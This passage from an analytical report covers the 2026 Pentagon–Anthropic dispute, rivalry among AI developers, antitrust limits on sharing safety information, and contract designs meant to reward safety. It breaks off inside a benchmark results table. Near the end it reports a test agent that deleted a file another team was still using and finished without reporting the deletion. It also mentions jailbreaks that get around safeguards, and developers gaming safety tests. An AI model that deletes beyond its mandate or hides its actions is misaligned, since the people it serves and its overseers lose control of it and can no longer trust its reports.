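Both rulings may still change. The government was likely to appeal against Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the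 case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts' explanations have different implications for other developers. If Lin is right that the government was punishing public criticism, a developer can probably still refuse a term as long as it does so quietly, but the public would then learn less about the risks of military AI. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the government acted because Anthropic refused an essential term, staying quiet would not have protected Anthropic, and the government would get the terms it wants more often.

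### How rivals changed the bargaining

A developer can insist on a limit only if the buyer would rather accept it than switch, which depends on how far the developer leads the best rival that doesn't impose the limit. Suppose a limit makes a model worth $30 million a year less to a military office. If the best rival's model is worth $50 million a year less than the developer's model without the limit, counting the cost of switching, the office will accept the limit. If that gap shrinks to $10 million, the office will switch.

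By this measure Anthropic looked strong in February. It had no competitor on classified networks, and Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the government would have used its powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. But Anthropic offered to help with a handover, and Hegseth demanded six more months of service, so the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the alternatives, without having to either accept the limits or lose the model immediately.

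Altman described the same pressure from a supplier's side. He told OpenAI's staff that at least one other developer, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that officials would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". His remark was a prediction and does not show what xAI had agreed to. But if OpenAI believed it, that alone would make the company less willing to refuse a contract term.

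A rival that accepts every use the Pentagon wants also makes refusing less worthwhile. If Anthropic had been the only capable developer, its refusal might have prevented the uses it objected to. With others available, it could lose the business while the Pentagon used another developer's models for the same purposes. The remaining benefits of refusing are keeping Anthropic's own technology out of those uses and drawing public attention to the issue.

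Rivals can also make it easier for a company to refuse. Anthropic could withdraw and the military would still have access to advanced AI, and forcing a company to supply a product is harder to justify when others sell something similar. OpenAI may also have gained, because it was negotiating when the Pentagon was about to lose the only model on its classified networks. Officials therefore had more reason than usual to accept OpenAI's safeguards. Eight companies have been under agreement since May, so OpenAI has probably lost some of that advantage.

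Employees and customers pressed AI developers to keep limits on military use. Hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Tillipman attributes the amendments of 2 March to this backlash. Besides government contracts, AI developers compete for researchers and subscribers, and they can lose both by accepting every military demand.

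The letter also let employees press several companies for the same limits without raising the antitrust questions that a joint refusal by the companies would. The letter led to a change of wording, but OpenAI kept its deal and Google signed one in May.

### The cost of saying no

The Pentagon could have ended the dispute by buying from another supplier, but it tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers too. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In court, Anthropic estimated that if the sanctions stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue in 2026.

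Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the most Anthropic could have earned under its 2025 agreement. If another developer saw a 10% chance of a similar loss, the expected cost of refusing a term would be $200 million, equal to the maximum value of its own contract. A buyer that can cause losses this large can get developers to accept its terms even when its contracts are small.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nevertheless about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. This shows that a developer with enough commercial customers can survive a break with the Pentagon, though one that sold mainly to the government would have been in much greater danger. The wider sanctions could still have been harmful if Lin had not suspended them after four weeks. The narrower designation stayed in force, and Anthropic says that this year's blacklisting has cost it billions in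 lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Revenue might have grown even faster without the blacklisting.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that the government, not an AI company, should make military decisions. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and the D.C. Circuit majority held that balancing these risks is a job for the President and the Secretary. Michael also says Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to its bans. No commander could accept that in the middle of an operation, although Anthropic was offering exceptions, not asking to approve every use. A buyer with several suppliers also has good reason to want one set of rules, since users would otherwise have to remember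 a different list of forbidden uses for each model.

The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's exceptions would have restricted the military little in practice. This suggests that the Pentagon was defending the principle that suppliers do not set limits, and it weakens the claim that Anthropic's limits endangered troops.

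Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exceptions. It opposed autonomous weapons mainly because current models make mistakes, and a mistake with such a weapon could kill people. This objection deserves particular weight because a developer knows more than its customer about how its own model fails. A later model could resolve it by passing a demanding enough test. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is more political, because better models would make the problem worse. The company wanted to fill a gap in the law by contract, which could protect people until Congress acts, but only from uses of Anthropic's product.

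Michael's other argument, that depending on one model was a mistake, holds up well regardless of the dispute. He pointed out that the leading developer can change from month to month, so a military tied to one developer might be stuck with an inferior model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, added that people who can compare several models learn more quickly that the systems have different weaknesses. But this is also an argument for keeping Anthropic as one of several suppliers, because by excluding it the Pentagon gave up one of the few companies with a leading model.

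### What the dispute reveals about accidents

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about limits on use, so it is poor evidence about whether parallel contracts make developers careless. Nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic tested less because it had rivals, or that OpenAI won its deal by testing less. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each new version of Claude before using it, and the designation did not depend on the results. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

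The dispute over autonomous weapons involves accident safety as well as limits on use, because the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its ban without first settling whether Claude was reliable enough. Permission to use a model in such weapons removes one barrier to an accident, though the military won't necessarily use the model this way and Pentagon policy still applies to the weapons.

The dispute could also discourage developers from being open about faults. Anthropic told the Pentagon in writing what its model could not safely do, and held to that when the Pentagon objected. A competitor might decide it is safer to be vague about such doubts. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies warned Lin that the sanctions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Their fear is reasonable, but so far it rests mainly on their own statements, not on any known case of a developer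 hiding a fault. Altman told his staff that the Pentagon would still listen to OpenAI's technical advice, though not to its opinions on military operations. The Pentagon could therefore still listen to a warning that a model misidentifies targets if the developer presents it as technical advice.

At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They offered this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude a vendor it did not trust. But the models that replaced Claude are also unpredictable and opaque, so excluding Anthropic did not make the military's AI more predictable.

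The most direct evidence about accident safety is in Hegseth's January memo, where he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. All of the department's suppliers could read that sentence and infer that their customer would forgive imperfect alignment more readily than delay.

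## Sharing safety information and agreeing on terms: weapons laboratories and AI developers

A company that could lose business by admitting doubts about its product has a good reason to keep quiet about them. The US government has largely avoided this problem with nuclear weapons, even though it has paid two rival laboratories to design them since 1952. That year, Livermore opened in California as a competitor to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. Each laboratory now regularly looks for mistakes in the other's work.

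### How the two laboratories check each other

During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design new warheads, and the government tested their designs with nuclear explosions. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) reports that the laboratories reviewed each other's designs less often and less formally in those years because they could rely on tests. Since the US stopped explosive testing in 1992, the laboratories have had to judge ageing and modified warheads from computer simulations, records of old tests and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Review by the other laboratory therefore matters much more than it used to.

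In the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, each of the two weapons laboratories uses its own methods to assess warheads that the other designed. A reviewer needs the design, the test records and enough money to run its own calculations. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, can provide all of these because it funds both laboratories and the government owns them and their designs. Private contractors run the sites, but they can't withhold a design from the other laboratory as a trade secret.

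The National Academies' committee judged this peer review "healthy and robust". Staff had many reasons to take part, including the fear of making an embarrassing mistake, and managers visibly valued the work. The committee's main complaint was that, outside the major reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold a review, whom to include or how to deal with the findings.

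The committee also wanted the laboratories to keep using different methods. Suppose each laboratory misses 20% of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both laboratories. But if half of each laboratory's misses come from an error in a computer model that both use, about 11% get past both. AI developers who test each other's models with similar tools would have the same problem.

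The study's summary credits the reviews with raising confidence in the warheads and finding cheaper ways to extend their lives, but it gives no example of one laboratory catching a fault in the other's design. Secrecy could easily explain this, but the case for the reviews still depends on the judgement of experts who examined the process, and there is no public count of the errors found.

The committee did document a failure to share. In the 2000s, the NNSA had the two laboratories compete to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was supposed to be safer and easier to make than existing warheads. Both produced innovative designs, but their experts had no chance to criticise each other's ideas, or to answer criticism, before the formal presentations to the NNSA and the potential users. The contest left "deep resentments". The committee recommended that in future the NNSA publish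 its requirements and selection criteria before work starts, and have each laboratory review the other's design before outsiders see the results.

So common ownership did not guarantee sharing once the laboratories were competing for a single award. The NNSA could have required them to share, as the Navy did when it made the two Tomahawk manufacturers teach each other how to build their halves of the missile.

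### Why an AI developer might keep quiet

A weapons laboratory that finds a fault in its own warhead can expect the government to pay for the repair, and it remains one of only two laboratories that can design warheads. Reporting a fault is riskier for an AI developer, which may lose the next order to a competitor and may also frighten commercial customers. A detailed report could also show rivals how its model works.

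Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its AI agent that three rivals' agents probably share. Warning them would prevent $40 million of harm but carries a 10% chance of losing the developer a $100 million order, an expected loss of $10 million. If the developer gains only $2 million from its rivals having fewer accidents, it will not warn them, even though the harm prevented would be four times the expected loss.

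Attacks by outsiders are easier to discuss. If criminals are trying to trick every company's model into helping write malicious code, a developer can warn the others without suggesting that its own product is worse than theirs. AI companies are therefore likely to share more about attackers than about their own models' accidents, and the available evidence fits this.

### What AI developers share now

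AI developers share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it has six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, is not a member, so the Forum includes only three of the four developers that won Pentagon contracts in 2025.

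In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds: weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Its examples of weaknesses are nearly all ways to attack a model, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around its safeguards. An agent that deletes a customer's records without any attacker involved might also count as a weakness, but the Forum doesn't emphasise such cases.

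The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures. They also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could have harmless or dangerous uses. This is real cooperation, but the update does not state how many reports each company made, how serious the problems were or whether anyone fixed a model as a result. It also lists new channels between companies and governments as a future priority.

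Developers also publish some information. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists at least seven reports by OpenAI on malicious uses of its models between February 2024 and June 2025. These reports, too, mostly describe what other people did with the technology.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and tested each other's models. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation, notes that they used only models that were already public. It cites an argument that antitrust worries may prevent joint work on unreleased models, where testing could do the most good. Test results for unreleased models would also show a rival what was coming and roughly when, so a company might well refuse to share them even if the law clearly allowed it.

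The developers have had trouble cooperating even against a common opponent. Chinese companies have been training their models on the answers of American models, a way of copying abilities known as distillation. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in April 2026 that they would share information about distillation through the Forum. But Meserole testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law to even have a conversation" about identifying it, and had not discussed how to counter it.

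His testimony appears in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article by people who helped develop a bill to exempt such cooperation from antitrust law. They argue that fear of that law is a central reason developers share so little. Employees often tell them this in private, and company lawyers can take so long to approve a conversation that busy researchers don't ask. The article concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also be to blame.

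These explanations are hard to separate, because a company that would rather keep a secret can always cite legal advice. But legal concerns do not seem to be the only obstacle, since the same companies share jailbreaks under the same law, and the Forum says its procedures ensure that they comply with it.

The government learns some things about developers' models that their rivals do not. Under their 2025 contracts, developers brief the Pentagon on the risks of future models. They also let the Commerce Department test some models before release. Similarly, a government agency sees both weapons laboratories' designs. But the laboratories also check each other's designs, and nothing in the known contract terms has AI developers check each other's models.

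### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", which means the companies lose without a chance to justify what they did. Section 1 does not apply to a company that acts alone.

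**Sharing safety information.** Telling a rival about a jailbreak is probably legal under antitrust law, because it doesn't limit what either company sells or charges. The risk is that the companies go on to discuss prices, customers or launch dates. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said it should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. They have not issued a similar statement about AI. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they no longer considered reliable. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on a replacement but had not released a draft, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*.

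A company can ask either agency for an opinion in advance, but Just Security points out that this often takes months. That is too long to wait when hackers are already exploiting a flaw.

**Agreeing on a minimum safety standard.** Industries often set joint standards, usually through a body open to many companies. An AI standard might define a test and let each developer publish its score. The legal risk is greater if the developers also agree not to sell any model that fails, or write a test that mainly excludes smaller rivals. Steel companies used a standard to exclude a rival product in 1980, when they packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic pipe for electrical wiring out of its code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to them.

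One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another thinks a standards body could deal with AI safety under existing law.

**Agreeing to delay a release.** This is much riskier because an agreement to hold back products looks like a limit on output. Felstead describes a proposal by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and its rivals pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. A binding agreement with inspections and penalties would be more likely to hold, but the inspections and penalties would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement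 existed. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor would be easier to defend, though a court might still see them as an agreement between rivals.

A safety motive may not help in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineering society whose ethics code forbade competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar argument, that strongly rewarding the qualities a buyer can measure harms the ones the buyer can't. The Court called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, so an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was dangerous.

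Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't their customers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose 20 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for six months because developers had agreed to delay a better model. Their losses would total $240 million, and the companies could owe $720 million.

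AI developers already face this risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September 2026 lawsuit accused the four companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers. The filing is only an accusation. A few days earlier, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but this does not establish that they agreed to slow development.

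### The lawyers who stopped taking cases

Suppliers can also agree among themselves to reject a buyer's terms. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court case *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), in which the buyer was a government.

In the early 1980s the District of Columbia paid private lawyers to represent defendants who could not afford a lawyer. About 100 lawyers did most of this work and earned nearly all their income from it. They received $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour out of court, rates set in 1970. In August 1983 the mayor told them he sympathised but had no money for an increase.

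The lawyers agreed to take no new cases from 6 September unless the city raised their pay. About 90% of the regulars joined in. Nobody could replace them, and within ten days senior figures in the courts believed the system was "on the brink of collapse". The mayor promised $35 an hour immediately and supported a later rise to $55 in court and $45 outside. The city council approved the $35 rate on 20 September, and the lawyers went back to work the next day.

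The FTC prosecuted the lawyers' association and four of its officers. The lawyers argued that better pay would give poor defendants better representation. The judge who first heard the case rejected their legal defences but wanted to dismiss it anyway, because city officials thought the outcome was good and there was "no harm done". The FTC disagreed, calculating that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year, when the lawyers' total fees in 1982 had been under $4.6 million.

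The Supreme Court sided with the FTC. It held that the lawyers had openly restricted price and output, and that their social aims did not make this lawful. They also could not rely on the rule that protects competitors who lobby the government together. They could campaign jointly for a new law, but not withhold their services until they got it.

The lawyers also compared their boycott to one by Black residents of Mississippi against white-owned shops, which the Court had protected in 1982. The Court replied that the lawyers, unlike those protesters, wanted an economic advantage for themselves. Finally, it rejected the appeals court's view that the FTC had to prove the lawyers had market power. It reasoned that every boycott sends a message, so an exception for boycotts with a message could cover any boycott.

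### Would the ruling cover a refusal over safety?

Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had agreed in February 2026 that none of them would supply the Pentagon unless it accepted a ban on autonomous weapons. Like the lawyers, they would have been competitors jointly withholding a service from a government with few alternatives, and they would have defended this as good for the public.

Unlike the lawyers, the developers would not have been asking for more money. The Court described the lawyers' agreement as a restraint on price as well as output, and distinguished it from the Mississippi boycott because its aim was economic. So the developers could argue that their refusal was closer to a political protest, since it would have cost them sales.

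That argument has weaknesses. The developers would have gained by agreeing, because none would then have had to fear losing the contract to a less restrictive rival. They might also have avoided lawsuits, resignations and cancelled subscriptions. Courts also don't treat a refusal as harmless just because it concerns something other than price. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurance companies. The dentists said insurers might misread the X-rays and deny patients proper care. The Court considered this defense under the rule of reason and rejected it because customers were entitled to decide what information they wanted to buy.

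The dentists' case fits a dispute over safety terms better than the lawyers' case does. It suggests that AI developers might get a chance to explain themselves but could still lose. They would find it easier to defend refusing to supply a model for a use in which tests showed it to be unreliable than refusing to support lawful surveillance they disliked.

The Pentagon would also have an unusual advantage in such a dispute, because the Justice Department, which belongs to the same administration, could sue the developers. The vaccine makers of 2020, by contrast, could cite their regulator's standards in support of their pledge.

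Each developer can still refuse the Pentagon's terms on its own. Tacit coordination is generally lawful too, but a court might infer an agreement from a record of private meetings between the developers about those terms.

### Should developers refuse together?

Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, published just before Anthropic's deadline, urged OpenAI and Google to "act collectively to reject" the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use. It argued that the scarcity of advanced models gave the companies that made them leverage, but only if they acted together. It also argued that if the companies gave way, nobody would believe their other promises about safety.

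Capable developers would have leverage if they all imposed the same limit, because an office would then have to accept it, use a worse model or do without. But a single developer that didn't impose the limit would give the office a choice again, and the article noted reports that xAI had already agreed that week to supply its Grok model for classified work without restrictions.

The main objection to a joint refusal is that it would let a few companies overrule an elected government. Officials can buy from another company if one refuses, but if every capable company refuses, the companies have in effect decided what the military may do. They might also agree later on a limit that protects their profits.

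Defenders of a joint refusal can reply that a government has no general right to make companies sell to it, and that it has powers other customers lack. It can pass a law, build its own model or, in some circumstances, compel production. This reply is weaker in practice, because building a competitive model takes years and Congress moves slowly, so a joint refusal could decide the matter for a long time.

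The objection is much weaker against developers that share evidence. If three companies each tested how well their models identify targets and published the error rates, officials would have important information and would still be free to buy the models. The companies could also jointly ask Congress to ban a use, and the lobbying rule protects such requests. Both steps leave the decision to the government, which may not listen.

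### Ways around the antitrust problem

Congress has already created one antitrust exemption that might fit. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the government sponsor "voluntary agreements" between competitors. Officials must first find a threat to national defence or to preparations for it, and the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies then have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment.

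The Pentagon's AI suppliers could use such an agreement to exchange accident reports or to keep to a common testing period before releasing a model. Because the government has to sponsor the agreement, the suppliers could not use it to resist the Pentagon.

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill with a wider exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure and AI that escapes human control. The bill would let companies share information and assistance to reduce these risks. For the same purpose, they could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI. Such an agreement would require prior written notice to the Justice Department, but not its approval.

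To prevent abuse, the bill would require companies to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the listed risks overall. However, the public would not see the companies' notices, so customers might never learn why a product was late.

It is less clear whether the bill would protect a joint refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Its ban on boycotts applies to the part on sharing information but not to the part on agreed limits, which covers limits on "use". Developers might therefore argue that they could jointly refuse to supply a model for weapons that operators could not reliably control. Mass surveillance is not among the six risks, so a joint refusal over it would probably remain unprotected. Many ordinary accidents, such as an agent losing a hospital's records,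 might not be serious enough to qualify either.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Senate's work on the annual defence bill earlier in the year also included a narrow antitrust exemption. The developers have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request "a ruse".

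Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a special exemption but thought official guidance would help. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to change than a law. But an article in Just Security argues that guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing, which is why Congress followed the 2014 statement on cyberattacks with a law in 2015.

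When the leading companies want permission to hold back products, there is reason to suspect them of trying to limit competition, because a slowdown could protect their position and keep prices high. That suspicion applies much less to an exemption that covers only hazard reports. Sharing those reports does not stop anyone from selling a better model, and smaller developers could benefit most if they received the reports too, since they have the least money to find the same faults themselves.

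## Contract terms that could reward safety

An antitrust exemption would allow developers to warn each other about hazards, but it would not make doing so profitable. A buyer can use its contracts to change what is profitable. It can choose from six main contract designs and combine them.

| Design | What it rewards | What the buyer must measure | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
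| Safety floor | Reaching a minimum standard | Whether a system passes | Train for the test, or lobby for a low pass mark |
| Evaluation advantage | Looking safer than other bidders | How much safer one bid is than another | Promise safety work that is hard to check later |
| Order shares tied to safety scores | Staying ahead of rivals each year | Relative safety, every year | Raise the score without improving the system, or agree with rivals not to compete on safety |
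| Payment after independent tests | Passing the tests | Whether the delivered version passes | Pick a lenient tester, or deliver a different version |
| Penalties or liability for accidents | Having fewer provable accidents | Accidents, their causes and their costs | Hide accidents or blame the user |
| Paid disclosure of incidents | Reporting faults | Whether a report is true and useful | Report trivial faults and omit embarrassing ones |

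### Minimum standards and extra points

A minimum safety standard applies to every developer, so nobody can win an order by skipping the required work, but it doesn't reward developers for exceeding it. Suppose a contract allows an agent to fail in at most 2% of trials. A developer at 1.9% gains nothing by spending $10 million to reach 0.5%, and one at 15% may decide not to bid. The standard mainly influences developers that fall just short of it. Officials must also be willing to enforce it when that leaves them with fewer suppliers than they want, which NASA found hard with Starliner.

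An evaluation advantage rewards safety improvements above the minimum, but only if safety has enough weight in the total score. Suppose $10 million would raise a bidder's safety score by 20 points out of 100, or its capability score by 8. If safety makes up 25% of the total and capability the other 75%, the safety work adds 5 points to the bid and the capability work adds 6, so the bidder will spend the money on capability. Safety has to make up more than about 29% of the total before the safety work adds more points. The right weight therefore depends on how much it costs bidders to raise their other scores.

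Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that giving safer suppliers an advantage in bid evaluation often has a stronger effect at first than setting a minimum requirement, because suppliers respond before a requirement is announced. Suppliers also know that such an advantage can later become a requirement. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies. It soon became, in practice, a condition of selling to them, and Congress later wrote it into law. A developer that expects the same to happen with AI safety tests has a reason to prepare for them early.

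### Withheld payments, liability and disclosure

The government paid Pfizer nothing until the FDA authorised its vaccine. A buyer of AI could hold back part of the price in the same way, until an independent tester approves the system. Suppose it withholds $40 million, and $15 million of safety work would raise the developer's chance of passing from 60% to 95%. The work is worth 0.35 × $40 million = $14 million to the developer, slightly less than it costs. The buyer would have to withhold about $43 million for the developer to break even on the work.

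That calculation assumes that a developer has only one chance to pass. If it can repair the system and pass six months later, failing costs it the repair plus the interest on the late payment. At 10% interest, a six-month delay in receiving $40 million costs only about $2 million. Withholding payment is a much stronger incentive when a developer that fails also loses the order, but then a buyer that needs the system has more reason to waive the test.

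A developer that chooses and pays its tester can look for a lenient one, so the buyer should choose the tester instead. Illinois may soon make independent testers easier to find. According to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026), it is the first state to pass a bill requiring yearly independent audits of the most advanced models.

Liability terms let the buyer make the developer pay for an accident after it happens, so nobody has to measure safety in advance. But courts are slow, and a developer may be unable to pay for the worst accidents. A large penalty also gives the developer a reason to hide what happened.

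*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) favours insurance as a partial solution. It cites owners of commercial buildings who made improvements, such as new roofs, to get lower premiums. A government could require its AI suppliers to carry insurance, and a careful supplier would then save money every year, even if no accident occurred. But the insurer would have to judge how safe a model is, which is the same problem the government faces as a buyer. Tomei and colleagues also acknowledge that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once.

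Contracts can also weaken liability. In *AI for Government* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring suggested that contractors selling AI to the government consider asking for indemnity under Public Law 85-804, which lets the government take on a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous risks. Indemnity would remove much of the contractor's financial reason to be careful, unless the government made it conditional on passing safety tests.

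Paying for incident reports addresses the opposite problem, in which a developer stays quiet to protect its sales. A flat fee is unlikely to work. In the earlier example, a developer expected to lose $10 million by warning its rivals about a shared flaw, so a $100,000 fee would not change its decision. A fee of more than $10 million would, but it would also attract exaggerated reports.

The buyer could promise not to count a promptly reported fault against a developer, and penalise faults the developer concealed. If officials discover one concealed fault in five and reporting a fault costs the developer $10 million, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to make concealment the worse choice. If the promise cuts the loss from reporting to $1 million, the penalty only has to exceed $5 million. Officials may find it hard to ignore a fault once they know about it, so a separate office could receive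 the reports and withhold the developer's name from those who award contracts.

### Dividing orders by safety score

The Air Force changed its two engine makers' shares every year, and a buyer of AI could do the same based on a safety score. Suppose developers A and B share $400 million a year. The buyer guarantees each $120 million and divides the other $160 million according to their scores. The scores start equal, so each developer gets $80 million of this. Half of any order is profit. A can raise its score by 30% through safety work that costs $15 million a year.

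If S is a developer's score, A's share of the $160 million is

S_A^k / (S_A^k + S_B^k)

where k determines how strongly the shares respond to the scores. If k is 1, shares are proportional to scores. A's share rises to 1.3 / 2.3 = 56.5%, which brings it $10.4 million in extra orders and $5.2 million in extra profit. The work costs $15 million, so A won't do it. Dividing the whole $400 million this way would not be enough either, because the sum would have to exceed $460 million.

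If k is 4, the 30% lead becomes a ratio of 2.86 to 1. A's share rises to 74%, which adds $38.5 million in orders and $19.3 million in profit. After paying for the work, A is $4.3 million better off. The work becomes profitable once k is slightly above 3.

B can do the same work, however. With k at 4, their profits change as follows:

| Who does the safety work | Change in A's profit ($ million) | Change in B's profit ($ million) |
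|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | +4.3 | −19.3 |
| Only B | −19.3 | +4.3 |
| Both | −15 | −15 |

Each developer earns more by doing the safety work, whether or not the other does it. If both do it, their shares return to half each, and each is $15 million worse off than if neither had. The buyer gets $30 million of safety work without raising its budget, at least until the developers raise their prices.

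A and B would therefore both gain by agreeing not to do the work. Antitrust law would probably forbid such an agreement, but two developers that understand the payoffs could easily both hold back without discussing it. If A does the work anyway, it gains $4.3 million in the first year, but once B responds, A loses $15 million in every later year compared with neither doing the work. The buyer can prevent both from holding back by setting a floor high enough to require the work, or make it harder by adding a third developer.

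Ranking developers against each other also discourages them from sharing what they learn. If A shows B how to make the same 30% improvement, A loses $38.5 million in orders. The buyer could avoid this problem by paying a fixed bonus of $20 million to each developer that improves its score by 30%, regardless of what the other does. Each would gain $5 million after paying for the work, and neither would lose anything by helping the other. But the buyer would have to pay $40 million for work it might have gotten for nothing through competition.

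A strong formula also magnifies mistakes in the scores. With k at 4, a developer whose score is 10% too high by luck receives an extra $15 million in orders. The formula can also reward cheating on the test. If A spent $2 million training its system on questions similar to those on the test, and this raised its score by 30% without making the system any safer, A would gain $17.3 million, four times what it gains from real safety work.

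Weakening the formula does not solve this, because a weak reward can still make gaming profitable while failing to cover the cost of real safety improvements. With k at 1, A still earns $3.2 million from the fake improvement but loses $9.8 million on the real one.

### What safety tests can measure

Most public data on AI model safety come from the developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched an independent alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task.

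*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent that did this in a government office would have caused a real accident.

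The results vary enormously:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
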